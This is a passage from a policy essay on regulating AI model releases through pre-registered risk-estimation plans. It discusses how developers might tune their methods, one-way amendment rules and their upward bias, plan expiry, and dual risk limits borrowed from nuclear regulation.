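Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group write detailed scenarios and a separate group, such as insurance underwriters, estimate how likely and how costly each would be. An American terrorism insurance programme already does part of this. In one of its scenarios, a car bomb containing 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta, with the wind blowing from the south-west. Insurers have to estimate their losses from this attack, although none like it has happened. They all receive the same details, so no insurer can choose a milder attack. However, the programme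 mainly requires estimates of losses, so it offers little guidance on estimating how likely an attack is.

A developer can also protect itself against choosing the wrong risk model by registering several, much as Vaccaro suggests for experiments. The final estimate then depends on the rule for combining the results, such as averaging them or taking the highest. Suppose three risk models give $6 million, $9 million and $18 million. The average is $11 million, which is over the limit. If the developer had also registered two lenient models that give $5 million and $7 million, the average would be $9 million. Using the highest result would stop lenient models from lowering the estimate, but then a single overcautious model could block the release.

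### Whether a departure has consequences

The evidence does not support relying on enforcement yet. Outsiders can detect a departure from a plan only if the plan is specific, and the leading developers' frameworks are not. In medicine, where plans are more specific, Goldacre and colleagues showed that departures can be detected, but that detecting them takes a lot of work and may have no consequences. A departure would reliably have consequences for the developer if a regulator could block the release, or refuse a change of method before it took effect, as bank supervisors can.

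### When the old method does more harm

A frozen method can be much further from the truth than a tuned one. Barnett and Thiergart describe a test in which the model GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a common type of software flaw. After a project called Naptime gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% of the flaws with one attempt at each, and all of them with several. If the cyber estimate were proportional to this success rate, it would have risen at least 14-fold, and a method frozen with the old software would have missed that rise. The developer's four reductions of 20% changed its estimate by a factor of only 2.4. Barnett and Thiergart chose the case because the jump was so large, so it is not typical.

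An expiry date limits how outdated a plan can become. The regulator might let each plan cover only one model, or lapse after six months. However, each renewal gives the developer another chance to choose a method when it knows the earlier results. If each of five new plans lowers the estimate by 10%, together they lower it by 41%, even if the developer follows every plan exactly. The regulator could reveal this by requiring the developer to apply each new plan to its previous model as well. If that model's estimate fell from $7 million to $6.3 million, the change must have come from the method. The developer would have to keep its old models and test records.

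A plan may also need changes before it expires. Under a one-way amendment rule, analysts can add a scenario or correct an input immediately if this raises the estimate. A change that lowers the estimate must pass an independent review or wait for the next plan. The specimen plan has a mild version of this rule. The rule counters the developer's incentive to find only changes that lower the estimate, and it would have let analysts use Naptime's better software at once.

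The rule also biases the estimate upwards. Suppose the first estimate is $8 million and nearly correct, because its errors roughly cancel out. The analysts then find ten genuine errors. Five of the corrections would each raise the estimate by 5%, and the other five would each lower it by 5%.

| Corrections accepted | Estimate | Under $10 million? |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | $7.9 million | Yes |
| Five increases and two reductions | $9.2 million | Yes |
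| Five increases only | $10.2 million | No |

In the last case, the rule stops the release of a model that meets the limit. More careful checking makes the bias worse. If the analysts found ten errors in each direction and corrected only those that raised the estimate, the figure would be $13 million. The developer would have a reason to discourage its staff from looking for errors.

Random variation has a similar effect. Suppose five teams make independent estimates that are correct on average, with a standard deviation of 20%. If the rule is to keep the highest, the result will be about 23% too high on average.

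Unrestricted additions can also let one extreme scenario determine the outcome. A loss of $1 trillion with a yearly probability of one in 100,000 adds $10 million to the estimate, which equals the entire limit. With so little evidence, experts could hardly distinguish that probability from one in a million, which would add only $1 million. Carpenter and colleagues call this danger hyperanxiety and expect a separate group of sceptical estimators to reduce it. But they assume in their model that these estimators make smaller errors about larger catastrophes, which is doubtful for catastrophes without precedent.

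The upward bias might be acceptable if it only offset an equally large bias from tuning, but nobody knows the size of either. The developer should therefore publish two figures, one with every sound correction and one under the one-way rule. Independent reviewers should consider reductions quickly. If a regulator wants a margin of safety, setting one openly, such as the specimen's 25%, is better than letting it depend on how many errors the analysts happen to find.

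### Estimates that no outcome can test

Unlike a bank, which can compare its daily risk figure with its actual losses, a developer has no losses against which to check its estimate for a catastrophe that has never happened. Carpenter and colleagues concede that in such cases "there is no reality check". They treat the estimators' errors as random and zero on average, so they make the estimate less certain without making it too high or too low. Motivated estimation violates this assumption because it biases the errors in one direction.

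Waiting to see whether the harm occurs is also a weak test. Suppose a developer estimates a 1% chance of disaster each year, but the true chance is 10%. Ten years without a disaster would have a probability of about 90% under the developer's estimate and 35% under the true chance, a ratio of only 2.6. The developer would also have replaced the model many times by then.

A regulator can check parts of the estimate much sooner. Ordinary break-ins are frequent, so the regulator could compare the predicted number of attackers, success rate and average loss with the next year's records. Horton and colleagues similarly recommend testing simulated people first in a related situation where researchers know how real people behave. They adjusted their simulated players to match people's choices in simple games about dividing money. These players then predicted people's behaviour in more complicated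 games far better than unadjusted AI models did.

A model that predicts well in familiar situations may not do so in new ones. Horton and colleagues cite a language model that learned taxi routes in New York. It predicted the turns on new trips accurately, but the map implied by its predictions left out some streets and included others that do not exist. When the researchers introduced detours, its predictions became much less accurate. A risk model that predicts ordinary break-ins well could similarly fail on a new kind of attack.

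Developers may also be more careful with predictions that someone will check. If their predicted losses from ordinary break-ins are repeatedly too low, the regulator has good reason to distrust their estimates of catastrophes. The regulator learns less from accurate predictions, because the analysts could have been honest about the figures that would be checked and lenient about the rest.

A regulator that cannot test an estimate could still make small changes to it matter less. Koessler and colleagues describe two limits in the British nuclear industry. The risk that a plant will kill a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. The limits are a factor of 100 apart, so four reductions of 20% could not move an estimate from above the upper limit to below the lower one. If AI regulators used two such limits, a developer whose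 estimate fell between them would have to justify the release in other ways, for example with stronger safeguards. Tuning an estimate to just below the upper limit would no longer be enough to permit the release. However, many estimates might fall between the limits, and the regulator would then have to decide those cases largely on other grounds.
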